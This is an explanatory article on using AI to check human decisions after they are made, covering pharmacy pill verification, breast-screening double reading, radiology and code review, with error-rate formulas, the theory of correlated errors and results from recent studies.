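# AI as a Second Reviewer of Human Decisions in Safety-Critical Work

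## What is AI review of a human decision?

AI review is the use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to check a decision that a person has already made, either before the decision takes full effect or soon after. For example, a pharmacist compares a photograph of a filled prescription bottle with a reference picture of the prescribed drug, judges that the two match and clicks "accept". Image-recognition software has classified the pills in the same photograph as a different product, so a message appears saying that the AI disagrees and asking the pharmacist to keep or change the decision. No message appears when the software's answer matches the pharmacist's. In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) tested this check on 50 licensed US pharmacists in a simulated dispensing task.

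The pharmacist's click is the first decision, the judgement a person makes before seeing anything from the AI. The message is a flag (or alert), a signal that the first decision may be wrong. A pharmacist who then changes the answer accepts the flag, and one who keeps it overrides the flag. When no message appears, the AI is silent, either because the pharmacist is right or because the pharmacist and the software have made the same mistake. A first decision may itself be a check on somebody else's work, as it is here, where the pharmacist is inspecting a bottle that a technician or a robot filled.

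### How people already check one another

*Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors* (Zheng, Rowell and colleagues, 2023) describes how pharmacies fill a prescription, a routine that ends with the pharmacist's final inspection. Staff enter the prescription into a computer, which produces a label. They pick the drug from stock by its National Drug Code, which identifies the product, then count the pills into the labelled bottle. The pharmacist opens the bottle, compares the pills' marking, colour, shape and quantity with a reference, checks the label, and either releases the drug or sends the prescription back to be started again. Barcode scanners help, but a barcode identifies the package the pills came from, which may not match what is in the bottle. Some pharmacies have a second person double-check, though this safeguard has its own weaknesses. Nearly a third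 of community pharmacists work alone, according to *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (2025), so they have no one to ask. Most pharmacists still inspect a physical bottle, but the industry is moving towards inspection by photograph, which image-recognition software can also check.

Breast screening in Europe relies on double reading. In Germany, two radiologists independently read four X-ray images of each woman. If either finds something suspicious, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, and the clinic recalls the woman for further tests only if the suspicion remains. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a control group screened without AI. Of every 1,000 women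 in that group, about 109 had their images discussed at a conference, 38 came back for tests and 6 were found to have cancer.

British screening centres use arbitration, a further human judgement, to settle a disagreement between readers or confirm a recall. Local rules vary. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied two London centres in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. One arbitrated only when the readers disagreed about a recall, which was 3.9% of cases with two human readers. The other arbitrated every proposed recall, including those both readers wanted, which was 11.3% of cases. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest double reading with consensus or arbitration over a single reader, based on evidence that their expert group rates as moderately certain.

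Software teams have code review. At Google, an engineer who wants to change the shared code uploads the proposed change, and one or more colleagues read it and comment. The engineer revises it, sometimes over several rounds, until a reviewer marks it "looks good to me". The change cannot go in without this mark, and by default one is enough. An owner of that part of the code and someone with proven command of the programming language must also approve the change, though one colleague often fills all these roles.

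Unlike a second radiologist, who reads the images afresh, a code reviewer sees the author's decision from the start and challenges it. Code review also has a broader aim than catching mistakes. Google considers making code understandable to later engineers a bigger benefit of review than checking that the code is correct, so a comment can be worth acting on even when there is no bug. This makes an "error" harder to define in code than in a filled prescription.

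### AI that does something other than review

AI can take part in all this work without reviewing anyone's decision. In another part of the experiment by Kim and colleagues, pharmacists saw the AI's comparison of the pills while they were still examining them. This is advice, and it leaves no independent first decision to check, because the pharmacist's answer may already reflect the AI's. Eye-tracking data in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* suggest that this influence starts early. Pharmacists always looked first at one of the two drug images when they worked without AI, but when an AI panel was on the screen, they looked first at its summary of matching features in about 42% of trials.

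Triage is a different use, in which the AI scores each case for risk before any person has judged it, and the score determines how much human attention the case gets. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies and found several versions of triage. In some, no human would read the lowest-risk images. In a large Swedish trial, every image had at least one human reader, and images in the highest risk band had two.

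The arrangement closest to AI review is replacement, in which the AI takes the place of one of two human readers. The AI classifies the images without using the first reader's conclusion, and disagreements go to arbitration. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* describes a more cautious variant, in which the AI counts as the second reader only where it agrees with the first, and a second human reads the images when it disagrees. A disagreement works much like a flag in AI review, so results from replacement are relevant to AI review. But replacement removes a human reading, whereas AI review only adds a check, so the fair comparison for replacement is with two human readers.

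The term "second reader" does not always mean AI review. In breast screening, an AI used as an "independent second reader" usually replaces a human reader. In chest imaging, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* defines a "second reader" as an AI that runs after the radiologist has read the scan, which is AI review.

Many studies also mix the arrangements. The German product that Eisemann and colleagues studied tagged low-risk examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist before the reading. If the radiologist read an examination as clear but the software had rated it highly suspicious, the software then showed an alert with the suspicious region marked. This second feature, which the makers call a safety net, is purely AI review. Radiologists had both features at once, so a comparison of results with and without the product measures their combined effect.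 In the Swedish trial, triage was combined with AI marks that radiologists could see on the higher-risk images as they read. Anyone using such results to judge AI review first has to work out which part of the effect came from the review.

Zheng and colleagues asked a focus group of eight pharmacists about three arrangements: pure AI review, where the AI checks after the pharmacist; the AI checking first and the pharmacist last; and the AI working alone, with pharmacists auditing it. The pharmacists thought pure AI review would improve accuracy and give them peace of mind, but they saw no gain in efficiency. They leaned towards a blend of the other two, with more human involvement for high-risk drugs. Eight people from two professional networks are weak evidence of what pharmacists in general want, but their point about efficiency seems right. Adding a check to an unchanged human routine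 takes time, and a short-staffed service has reason to prefer a system that removes human work.

### What can follow a flag

The mildest response to a suspected error is a passive note, which a person can ignore without having to respond. GitHub, a code-hosting company, offers an AI reviewer called Copilot that reads a pull request (a proposed code change) and by default leaves only comments, which do not count towards the approvals a project requires. Hospital software can also show passive notes. In *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019) presented the same advice about a heart-failure drug either as a line in the sidebar of the patient's record or as an alert that interrupted the clinician entering an order.

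The second kind, an interrupting alert, requires a response before work can continue. The pharmacy message and the German safety net are both examples. Some hospital alerts, known as soft stops, also require clinicians to give a reason if they want to proceed. Interruptions carry their own risks. *An Accessible Clinical Decision Support System to Curtail Anesthetic Greenhouse Gases* describes a system for anaesthetists that uses a coloured notice at the side of the screen, because an interrupting alert might fire during an emergency.

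A block goes further and prevents the action. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* gives the example of a hard stop that keeps a physician from ordering a scan outside the guidelines. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* explains that a human reviewer can block a software change by requesting improvements, but only if the project has turned on a rule that makes such requests binding. The change then has to wait until the same reviewer approves it.

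Since September 2026, administrators can let approvals from Copilot, GitHub's AI, count towards the number a pull request requires, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to certain files. If a project requires only one approval, Copilot's approval could let through a change that no second person has read.

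Finally, a flag can refer the case to a third person, as arbitration does in breast screening. The person whose judgement is in question then no longer makes the final decision, but the review takes up someone else's time.

### Four outcomes and how to measure them

The first decision is either right or wrong, and the AI either flags it or does not, so a review has four possible outcomes. The table shows how often each occurred in the 4,774 trials with after-the-decision review that Kim and colleagues analyzed in their experiment. They excluded trials with extreme swings in the pharmacists' trust ratings.

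| | First decision wrong | First decision right |
|---|---|---|
| **AI flags** | 194 (error caught) | 837 (correct decision wrongly challenged) |
| **AI silent** | 51 (error missed) | 3,692 (correct decision left alone) |

An error is "caught" once the AI flags it, but it is corrected only if the pharmacist then changes the answer. The acceptance rate is the share of flags after which people change their answer.

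Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a reader or system detects. Pharmacists made 245 wrong decisions and the AI flagged 194 of them, a sensitivity of 79%. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that the reader or system leaves unflagged. The AI left 3,692 of the 4,529 correct decisions unflagged, a specificity of 82%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right. The AI flagged 1,031 decisions, of which 194 were wrong, a positive predictive value of 19%.

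An AI can be right about four-fifths of the wrong decisions and four-fifths of the correct ones, and still be wrong in four flags out of five, if wrong decisions are rare. How common the problem is among all the decisions reviewed is called the base rate. Only 5% of the pharmacists' decisions were wrong, and correct decisions outnumbered wrong ones by about 18 to 1. The fifth of correct decisions that the AI wrongly flagged therefore far outnumbered the four-fifths of wrong decisions that it caught.

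These counts exaggerate how bad the flags would be in a working pharmacy. The researchers wanted to see how pharmacists react to AI mistakes, so they chose images that lowered the software's accuracy from its usual 98.5% to about 79%. On the other hand, errors are rarer in real pharmacies than in the experiment. Zheng and colleagues cite a figure of about 1.5% of prescriptions for errors that occur despite the pharmacist's check, and *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* gives an estimate of 2.4 in 100 for community pharmacies.

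Suppose pharmacists approve 10,000 prescriptions and 150 of them are wrong. An AI with 98.5% sensitivity and 98.5% specificity would flag about 148 of the wrong ones. It would also flag about 148 of the 9,850 correct ones, so half of its flags would be false. The weakened AI from the experiment would produce about 119 true flags and 1,820 false ones. The first calculation is probably too optimistic, because the software may do worse on the bottles that pharmacists get wrong than on bottles in general, and because some errors, such as a mistake on the label, would not show in a photograph of the pills.

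Sensitivity also depends on what counts as a real problem. In the London data of Warren and colleagues, two human readers with arbitration detected 93% of the cancers that the original screening had found. Their sensitivity was 48% when the count also included cancers found over the following 39 months, through symptoms or at the next screening. A human reader could have detected few of those later cancers at the time of the original screening. Sensitivities from two screening studies are therefore comparable only if both followed the women for a similar period and counted the same kinds of cancer.

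## When does a second check lower the total number of errors?

A second check corrects some errors but creates others when people abandon a correct decision after a false flag. The total number of errors falls only if the corrections outnumber the new errors and people still take enough care over their first decisions. Five rates are enough to calculate the change in total errors.

### The final error rate

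Let e be the share of first decisions that are wrong. The AI flags a share d of these errors (its sensitivity), and people accept a share a of those true flags. Each accepted flag removes an error, so e(1 − d·a) of all decisions stay wrong. The other 1 − e of first decisions are right. The AI flags a share f of them (one minus its specificity), and people accept a share b of these false flags, which turns (1 − e)·f·b of all decisions from right to wrong. Adding the two gives the final error rate, E:

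E = e(1 − d·a) + (1 − e)·f·b

The formula counts every accepted true flag as a correction. That always holds for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to recall a woman after breast screening. But a doctor choosing among a dozen diagnoses could replace one wrong answer with another.

Suppose people make 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and get 2% of them wrong, which is 200 errors. An AI that is wrong on 5% of cases reviews them all, and people accept 70% of its true flags and 3% of its false ones. If the AI's errors are independent of the people's, it flags 95% of the 200 errors, or 190, and people correct 133 of them. It also flags 5% of the 9,800 correct decisions, or 490, and people wrongly change about 15 of those. That leaves 67 old errors and 15 new ones, 82 in all.

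The table sets this result beside some less favourable ones.

| Situation | Wrong first decisions | Errors flagged | Errors corrected | New errors | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | – | – | – | 200 |
| Independent errors | 200 | 190 | 133 | 15 | 82 |
| Shared errors | 200 | 100 | 70 | 12 | 142 |
| Shared errors, few flags accepted | 200 | 100 | 30 | 4 | 174 |
| Shared errors, careless first decisions | 300 | 150 | 105 | 12 | 207 |

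When the AI and people share errors, the AI is still wrong on 5% of cases, but these include half of the cases that people get wrong, so d drops to 50%. The share of correct decisions that the AI flags, f, also drops slightly, to 4.1%, because fewer of its mistakes fall on cases that people got right. If people then tire of false flags and accept only 30% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, the service handles 500 flags and ends up with 26 fewer errors, leaving 174.

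In the last row, acceptance returns to 70% and 3%, but people rely on the AI to catch their mistakes, and their own error rate rises to 3%. The final error count is higher than it would be without review. At these rates, this happens once first decisions are wrong more than about 2.9% of the time.

That result depends on what kind of errors carelessness adds. The figure of 207 assumes that the AI misses half of the extra errors, as it does with the original ones. If the extra errors were slips unrelated to the AI's weaknesses, it would flag 95 of the additional 100, and about 175 errors would remain. Carelessness is therefore most dangerous when people skip difficult cases that the AI also tends to miss.

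If e stays the same, review lowers the total number of errors when a divided by b is larger than the number of false flags per true flag. With shared errors there are 400 false flags and 100 true ones, so people must accept true flags at more than four times the rate of false ones. In the pharmacy experiment by Kim and colleagues, the ratio would have to be above 4.3. People who could not tell true flags from false ones would accept both at the same rate, so review would add errors in either setting.

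In a yes-or-no task, accepting every flag would replace the original answers with the AI's and raise the number of errors in this example from 200 to 500, while ignoring every flag would leave it at 200. An AI that is less accurate than the people it reviews can still be useful, but only if they can tell its correct flags from its wrong ones. Even judging every flag correctly would not fix the errors the AI doesn't flag. If the AI makes 100 of the same 200 errors as the people, those 100 will remain.

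### How shared errors change the sum

The number of shared errors follows from three quantities: the person's error rate e, the AI's error rate m, and the correlation r between their errors. Give the person a score of 1 for each wrong case and 0 for each right one, and do the same for the AI. The correlation between the two sets of scores is the excess of joint errors over chance, P(both wrong) − e·m, divided by the product of the two standard deviations, √(e(1−e)) and √(m(1−m)). Rearranging gives a formula that Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals*, also use:

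P(both wrong) = e·m + r·√(e(1−e)·m(1−m))

In a yes-or-no task, the AI disagrees with the person only when exactly one of them is wrong. It is therefore silent on every joint error, and the formula fixes both flag rates:

d = 1 − P(both wrong)/e

f = (m − P(both wrong))/(1 − e)

In the example, e·m is 0.001, so chance alone would produce 10 joint errors in 10,000 decisions. The square root is about 0.0305. A correlation of just under 0.3 raises the joint errors to 100, which gives the 50% and 4.1% used above.

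In this example, even a correlation of 0.3 multiplies the joint errors by ten, because joint errors are so rare under independence. The correlation cannot go above about 0.62, where the AI is wrong on every case that the person gets wrong and catches nothing. Its lower limit is about −0.03, where the AI catches every error. So when both are usually right, an AI can hardly do better than err independently of the person, but it can do much worse.

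Errors are easier to catch in tasks with many possible answers. Even when a person and an AI are both wrong, they can give different answers, and their disagreement signals a possible error.

### Why independent workers fail together

Two workers who never communicate can still make correlated errors. Software engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Some critical systems used a similar design in the 1980s, including the slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310, which ran two separately written programs and disconnected if their outputs diverged too far. Calculations of the benefit assumed that separately written programs would fail independently.

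Knight and Leveson reported a direct test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

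Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 127 would be expected if the versions failed independently, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). On two tests, eight versions failed at once. Shared teaching does not explain this, since the common faults all appeared at both universities.

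Some of the shared mistakes were misunderstandings of mathematics. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, forming an angle of either zero or 180 degrees. This omission caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

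Knight and Leveson tested one small problem. They concluded that systems with multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that multiple versions are useless.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why separately written programs can fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others. An input's difficulty is the share of all programmers whose programs would fail on it. If two programmers are picked at random, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. Failures are independent only if the variance is zero, meaning every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt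 and Lee considered unlikely in most applications.

The same reasoning applies when one person checks another. Suppose 9,500 of 10,000 cases are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and each reader errs on 40% of the other 500, making 200 errors. Even if neither reader influences the other, both will err on 40% of 40% of the hard cases, which is 80. The second reader will therefore catch 60% of the first reader's errors. If each reader's overall error rate of 2% applied equally to every case, they would share only 4 errors, and the second reader would catch 98%.

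Cases that are hard for people may not be hard for an AI. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to programs written by different methods, and shows that using diverse methods lowers the chance of joint failure. The benefit depends on the covariance in difficulty, which measures how far the cases that are hard for one method are also hard for the other. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that if this covariance is negative, two versions together are more reliable than they would be if they failed independently, but it describes negative covariance as unlikely. The possibility that people and AI find different cases hard is the theoretical reason to use an AI as the second checker, even one that is less accurate than a second person would be.

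Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied the model to a radiologist using software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. In their example, which uses invented but realistic figures, 90% of cancers are easy to see and 10% are difficult. The software fails to mark 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. The reader misses 14% of easy cancers when the software has marked them and 18% when it hasn't. For difficult cancers, the reader misses 40% with a mark and 90% without. Overall, the reader misses 18.9% of cancers.

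Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth barely lowers this total, to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%, although they are only a tenth of all cases. An AI's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value as a reviewer, because a developer could raise that average a good deal by improving the software on cases that people already get right.

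The example also shows that changing one rate in the error formula can change the others. An AI that learns to flag harder errors raises d, but it may also lower a, because people may find those flags harder to judge.

Correlated errors reduce the benefit of a second check without necessarily eliminating it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile experiment with programs written by AI systems. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests, and they failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Yet taking the majority answer from groups of three programs reduced average failures from 387 for a single program to 131, and about two-thirds of the groups never failed. The voting was automatic, so nobody could dismiss a correct majority, whereas a person who makes the final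 decision in a review can dismiss a correct answer.

### Better than the person, or better than either

The claim that AI review reduces errors can mean that the person and the AI together make fewer errors than the person alone. A stricter meaning is that they make fewer errors than either would alone, which researchers call complementarity or synergy.

When an AI is more accurate than the people it reviews, its review can reduce their errors but still leave more than the AI would have made alone. Suppose people make 200 errors in 10,000 decisions, the AI makes 100 on the same decisions, and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. If the people accept 30% of the AI's true flags and 1% of its false ones, about 154 errors remain, compared with 100 if the AI's answers had been used unedited.

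*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). But they did worse than whichever did better alone in the same experiment, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 where people were more accurate than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was more accurate. One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns with the same basic design. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together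 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. That would fit the error formula, where the gain depends on accepting true flags much more often than false ones, but the analysis did not test this explanation.

The pattern has held up with newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI's performance alone, which the second comparison requires.

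These averages are weak evidence about AI review. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving input from an AI, but the researchers did not compare results by whether the person had already decided before receiving that input. The results also varied widely between experiments, so −0.23 is not a good estimate of the effect of adding a check to a pharmacy or a screening clinic.

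If the law or professional rules require a human decision, it is enough that the person makes fewer errors with AI review than without it. The stricter comparison, with the AI alone, matters when the AI could do the whole job, because it shows whether giving people the final decision lowers accuracy. Often the AI could not do the whole job. Pill-recognition software, for example, cannot replace a pharmacist who also checks the label.

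Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a poor reader and a poor AI can do better together than either does alone, and so pass the stricter test, but still be unsafe. They add that the test doesn't account for the size of the gain or the effort it took. The error formula also doesn't account for how harmful each error is, since it counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall as one error each.

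### Theorems about when combinations can win

Several papers from 2026 try to specify when a person and an AI together can be more accurate than either alone. According to Guo and colleagues, this is possible only if the correlation between the person's errors and the AI's is below a certain threshold. When both have the same accuracy, A, Guo and colleagues' formula for the threshold reduces to A²/(1 − A). At 50% accuracy, which is the same as guessing on a yes-or-no question, the threshold is 0.5.

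The formula gives 48 at 98% accuracy and already exceeds 1 at about 62%. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so above that accuracy the condition rules nothing out. According to a footnote in the paper, the formula is exact only near chance, and the threshold for highly accurate parties also depends on other quantities. The paper's plain-language summary is inconsistent. In it, the threshold is 0.8 for 80% accuracy, which implies that the threshold rises with accuracy, yet near-perfect parties need a correlation near zero.

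The general idea has some support in the data. Across 4,000 pairings of a person with an AI on an image-classification task, pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points over their better member, and pairs above it gained almost nothing. But the methods for combining answers that Guo and colleagues compared were right only about 78% to 82% of the time, so the threshold is not a sound basis for approving or rejecting a review system for work that people already do at 98% accuracy. It is safer to count the shared errors, measure the two acceptance rates and put them into the error formula.

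The theorem also covers only rules that combine two answers and two levels of confidence. But a flag can prompt a radiologist to go back to the image, where they may notice something that both the first reading and the AI missed.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) considers people who treat the AI's information as independent of their own when the two overlap. In this model, a person and an AI together can do better than either alone only if the overlap is not too large, and the range of AI ability for which this is possible narrows as the overlap grows. The worked example shows how such a mistake could affect the way people interpret the absence of a flag. A decision that the AI leaves unflagged has about a 0.1% chance of being wrong if errors are independent, but about a 1% chance if they are shared. A person who wrongly assumes independence would therefore underestimate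 the chance of error about tenfold.

People seldom know how good the AI is on their own cases. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) asked when someone without this knowledge can be sure of gaining from an AI's forecast. If the person's errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, the person only needs to know that the AI's forecasts have at least some minimum relation to the truth. Giving those forecasts a small weight then guarantees an improvement on average. If the errors are positively correlated, a guaranteed gain requires a better AI or a less accurate person, and the requirement grows stricter the more the errors overlap. A guarantee is therefore hardest to obtain in expert work. Their main model concerns numerical forecasts with bell-shaped errors, so its conditions do not carry over directly to yes-or-no decisions. A service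 can also remove much of the uncertainty about the AI's accuracy by recording how its flagged and unflagged cases turn out.

Studies differ on whether human and AI errors overlap enough to matter. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which pooled answers from people and AI were more accurate than those of either group alone, because their systematic errors differed. But Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and large language models were positively correlated in forecasting and social science. Telling the models to focus on factors that others might have missed weakened the correlation but did not reliably remove it.

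## Do people and AI miss the same things?

In most studies that have counted shared errors, people and AI miss the same things more often than they would by chance. But the overlap is far from complete, and a good system catches many problems that a person has missed. How many it catches depends heavily on the system, and a large share of the extra findings are false or too minor to change anything.

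### Bleeds, cancers and fractures

The most useful count comes from a Stockholm hospital where an on-call radiologist, usually a trainee, reads each emergency head scan and a specialist reads it again within a few days. Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, later ran three AI systems on 3,902 of these scans to look for bleeding inside the skull. The researchers confirmed a bleed in 176. The first reader had missed 24 of these, and at least one AI system flagged each of the 24. The second reader had already found 16 of them, but both radiologists had missed the other eight, which were found only through the AI.

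The table compares each checker's misses with the first reader's. The chance column gives the number of misses the two would share if their errors were independent. Aidoc makes one of the systems, and the vendors of the other two asked for anonymity.

| Checker | Bleeds missed (of 176) | Misses shared with first reader | Shared misses expected by chance | First reader's misses caught (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
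| Second radiologist | 8 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| Aidoc | 17 | 7 | 2 | 17 |
| System B | 64 | 21 | 9 | 3 |
| System A | 68 | 18 or 21 | 9 | 6 or 3 |

(The paper gives two different counts for System A.)

Aidoc and the first reader missed three times as many of the same bleeds as they would have if their misses were independent. Among the bleeds, the correlation between their misses was about 0.26, close to the 0.3 assumed in the worked example under "When does a second check lower the total number of errors?". Aidoc still caught one more of the first reader's misses than the second radiologist did. The second radiologist missed nothing that the first had found, probably because the second had access to the first report.

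Because of the overlap, all three systems did worse on the bleeds that the first reader had missed, which are the ones a reviewer is needed to catch. Aidoc found 71% of these, compared with 93% of the bleeds that the first reader had reported. System B found 13% of the missed bleeds and 72% of the reported ones. Only the rates for missed bleeds belong in the error formula.

The gap between the systems is wider when false flags are counted. Radiologists reviewing Aidoc's flags would have seen at most 39 false ones alongside the 17 true ones, compared with up to 94 false and 3 true for System B. Järlevi and colleagues calculate that the first reader and Aidoc together would find 96% of bleeds, but they assume radiologists accept every true flag and dismiss every false one.

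Nobody re-examined the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three systems had called clear. A scan with a bleed that all five missed therefore counts as healthy, so the true overlap may be larger than the table shows.

Breast cancer studies can partly avoid this problem, because a cancer that everyone missed may be diagnosed later. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports 26 cancers on which people and AI disagreed, from a set of 1,829 mammograms with known outcomes. The AI missed 15, and at least one human reader missed each of the other 11. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those people missed.

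Fourteen radiologists then looked at these images afresh. They rated the cancers that people had missed "very likely" malignant in 33% of readings, compared with 20% for the cancers that the AI had missed, though the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, people sometimes overlook a large cancer that they would recognise on another look, and a second check should catch that kind of mistake. But van Winkel and colleagues selected only cases where people and AI disagreed, so their sample can be used to compare the two kinds of miss but not to estimate how often people and AI miss the same cancer.

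A small Australian study, *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (Lewis, Wells and colleagues, 2026), compared the errors of 35 readers and an AI on a complete set of 30 mammograms showing calcium deposits, 10 of them from women with cancer. Most readers were wrong on each of six cases and the AI was wrong on seven, but only one case was in both groups. Independent errors would produce about 1.4 shared cases, so this result gives no sign of correlation. Thirty cases are too few to rule it out, though, and the researchers note that in their earlier work, AI systems and human readers had difficulty with much the same cases.

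An AI can also catch few of the experts' errors while making many of its own. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial system on X-rays of children with brittle-bone disease, a group it had not specifically been trained for. At least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the AI on 86 findings. The radiologists were right on 76 of these, where the AI had missed 52 fractures and reported 24 that weren't there. The AI was right on the other 10, but only three of those were fractures that most of the radiologists had missed.

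That comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage, since a majority of seven specialists is more reliable than the single radiologist whose work an AI would normally check. When the same radiologists read the X-rays again at least eight weeks later with the AI's marks on screen, their average accuracy per examination rose from 83% to 91%. They marked fewer false fractures (an average of 36, down from 59) but missed slightly more real ones (47 of 206, up from 41). So although the AI was a weaker reader than the radiologists, it helped them, mainly by reducing their false alarms. Practice may explain part of the gain, because no group read the X-rays twice without AI.

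### What the extra finds are worth

When an AI finds something missing from a report, the omission may not matter. In *Worthwhile or Not?*, Mueller, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial system on 854 routine brain scans from a Munich hospital to look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Specialists who re-read the scans identified 71 possible aneurysms, 67 of which the original reports had left out. The AI found 63 of those 67. The specialists rated 14 of the 63 as certain aneurysms, 15 as likely and 34, just over half, as unlikely.

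The AI made 314 marks to produce these finds, and the specialists rejected 248 of them outright. More than a hundred of the rejected marks weren't on an artery. Mueller and colleagues then combined these scans with 907 from psychiatric inpatients. They estimated that with routine AI checking, one scan in 24 would lead to follow-up imaging, and one in 221 would reveal a probable aneurysm for which a standard scoring system did not clearly advise against treatment.

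It is also unclear how many of the 67 omissions were oversights. Doctors had requested nearly all of the re-read scans without asking about aneurysms. Most of the newly found aneurysms were only 2 to 4 mm across, so radiologists may have seen some of them and left them out. The AI's misses are probably undercounted, because the specialists re-read only the scans it had marked and 75 chosen at random.

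AI and radiologists disagreed far more often about chest scans at a Boston hospital, but the disagreements almost never revealed a mistake in the radiologist's report. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared 650 radiology reports with the output of an AI system that finds and measures small growths in the lung. The two differed in 546 cases, 340 of which involved a growth large enough to affect the patient's care. An experienced chest radiologist reviewed the differences and agreed with the original report in all but two.

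The radiologists could see the AI's output while they wrote their reports, so the figure of only two corrections from 546 disagreements doesn't measure how many errors AI review would catch. If the AI drew their attention to a growth they had overlooked, they could add it to the report, and the case would then count as agreement. In most of the remaining disagreements, a radiologist had already had the chance to consider the AI's answer and reject it. The adjudicator also knew which answers came from the AI and may have favoured those of a fellow radiologist.

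Finding a disease earlier would be a stronger benefit. *Enabling earlier detection of spinal lesions in CT imaging with artificial intelligence* (Fritzsche, Kara-Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) studied 265 patients whose scans had led to a report of cancer in the spine. The researchers ran their company's AI on an earlier scan of each patient, on which nobody had reported the cancer. The AI marked something on 200 of the 265 earlier scans.

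The researchers excluded 163 of the 200 cases. In 85, the AI had marked a different place from the later cancer. In 43, the later finding was unsuitable for the comparison, for example because it was not malignant or had not changed. In 25, the AI's mark was a false positive on a harmless change. The other 10 had technical faults or a later scan that already showed obvious spread.

That left 37 patients. A radiologist looking back without the AI could see the cancer in 25 of them, so those may well have been ordinary oversights. The radiologist could not see the other 12 cancers unaided, and the AI had marked them an average of 228 days before they appeared in a report. These 12 are the best evidence here that an AI can detect something people can't, but the evidence is weak because one radiologist judged every case, 15 of the 37 patients had no later scan to confirm the diagnosis, and all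 the researchers work for the company that makes the software. The study also cannot show how many false flags the AI would raise among ordinary patients, because every patient in it later had a report of cancer.

### Shared misses in code review

Human and AI code reviewers often comment on different things. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) compared 447 suggestions people had made on proposed code changes with ChatGPT-4 Turbo's reviews of the same code. The model, which is now very old, raised only 10% of the points people had raised. The researchers judged about 40% of a sample of its other comments to be meaningful.

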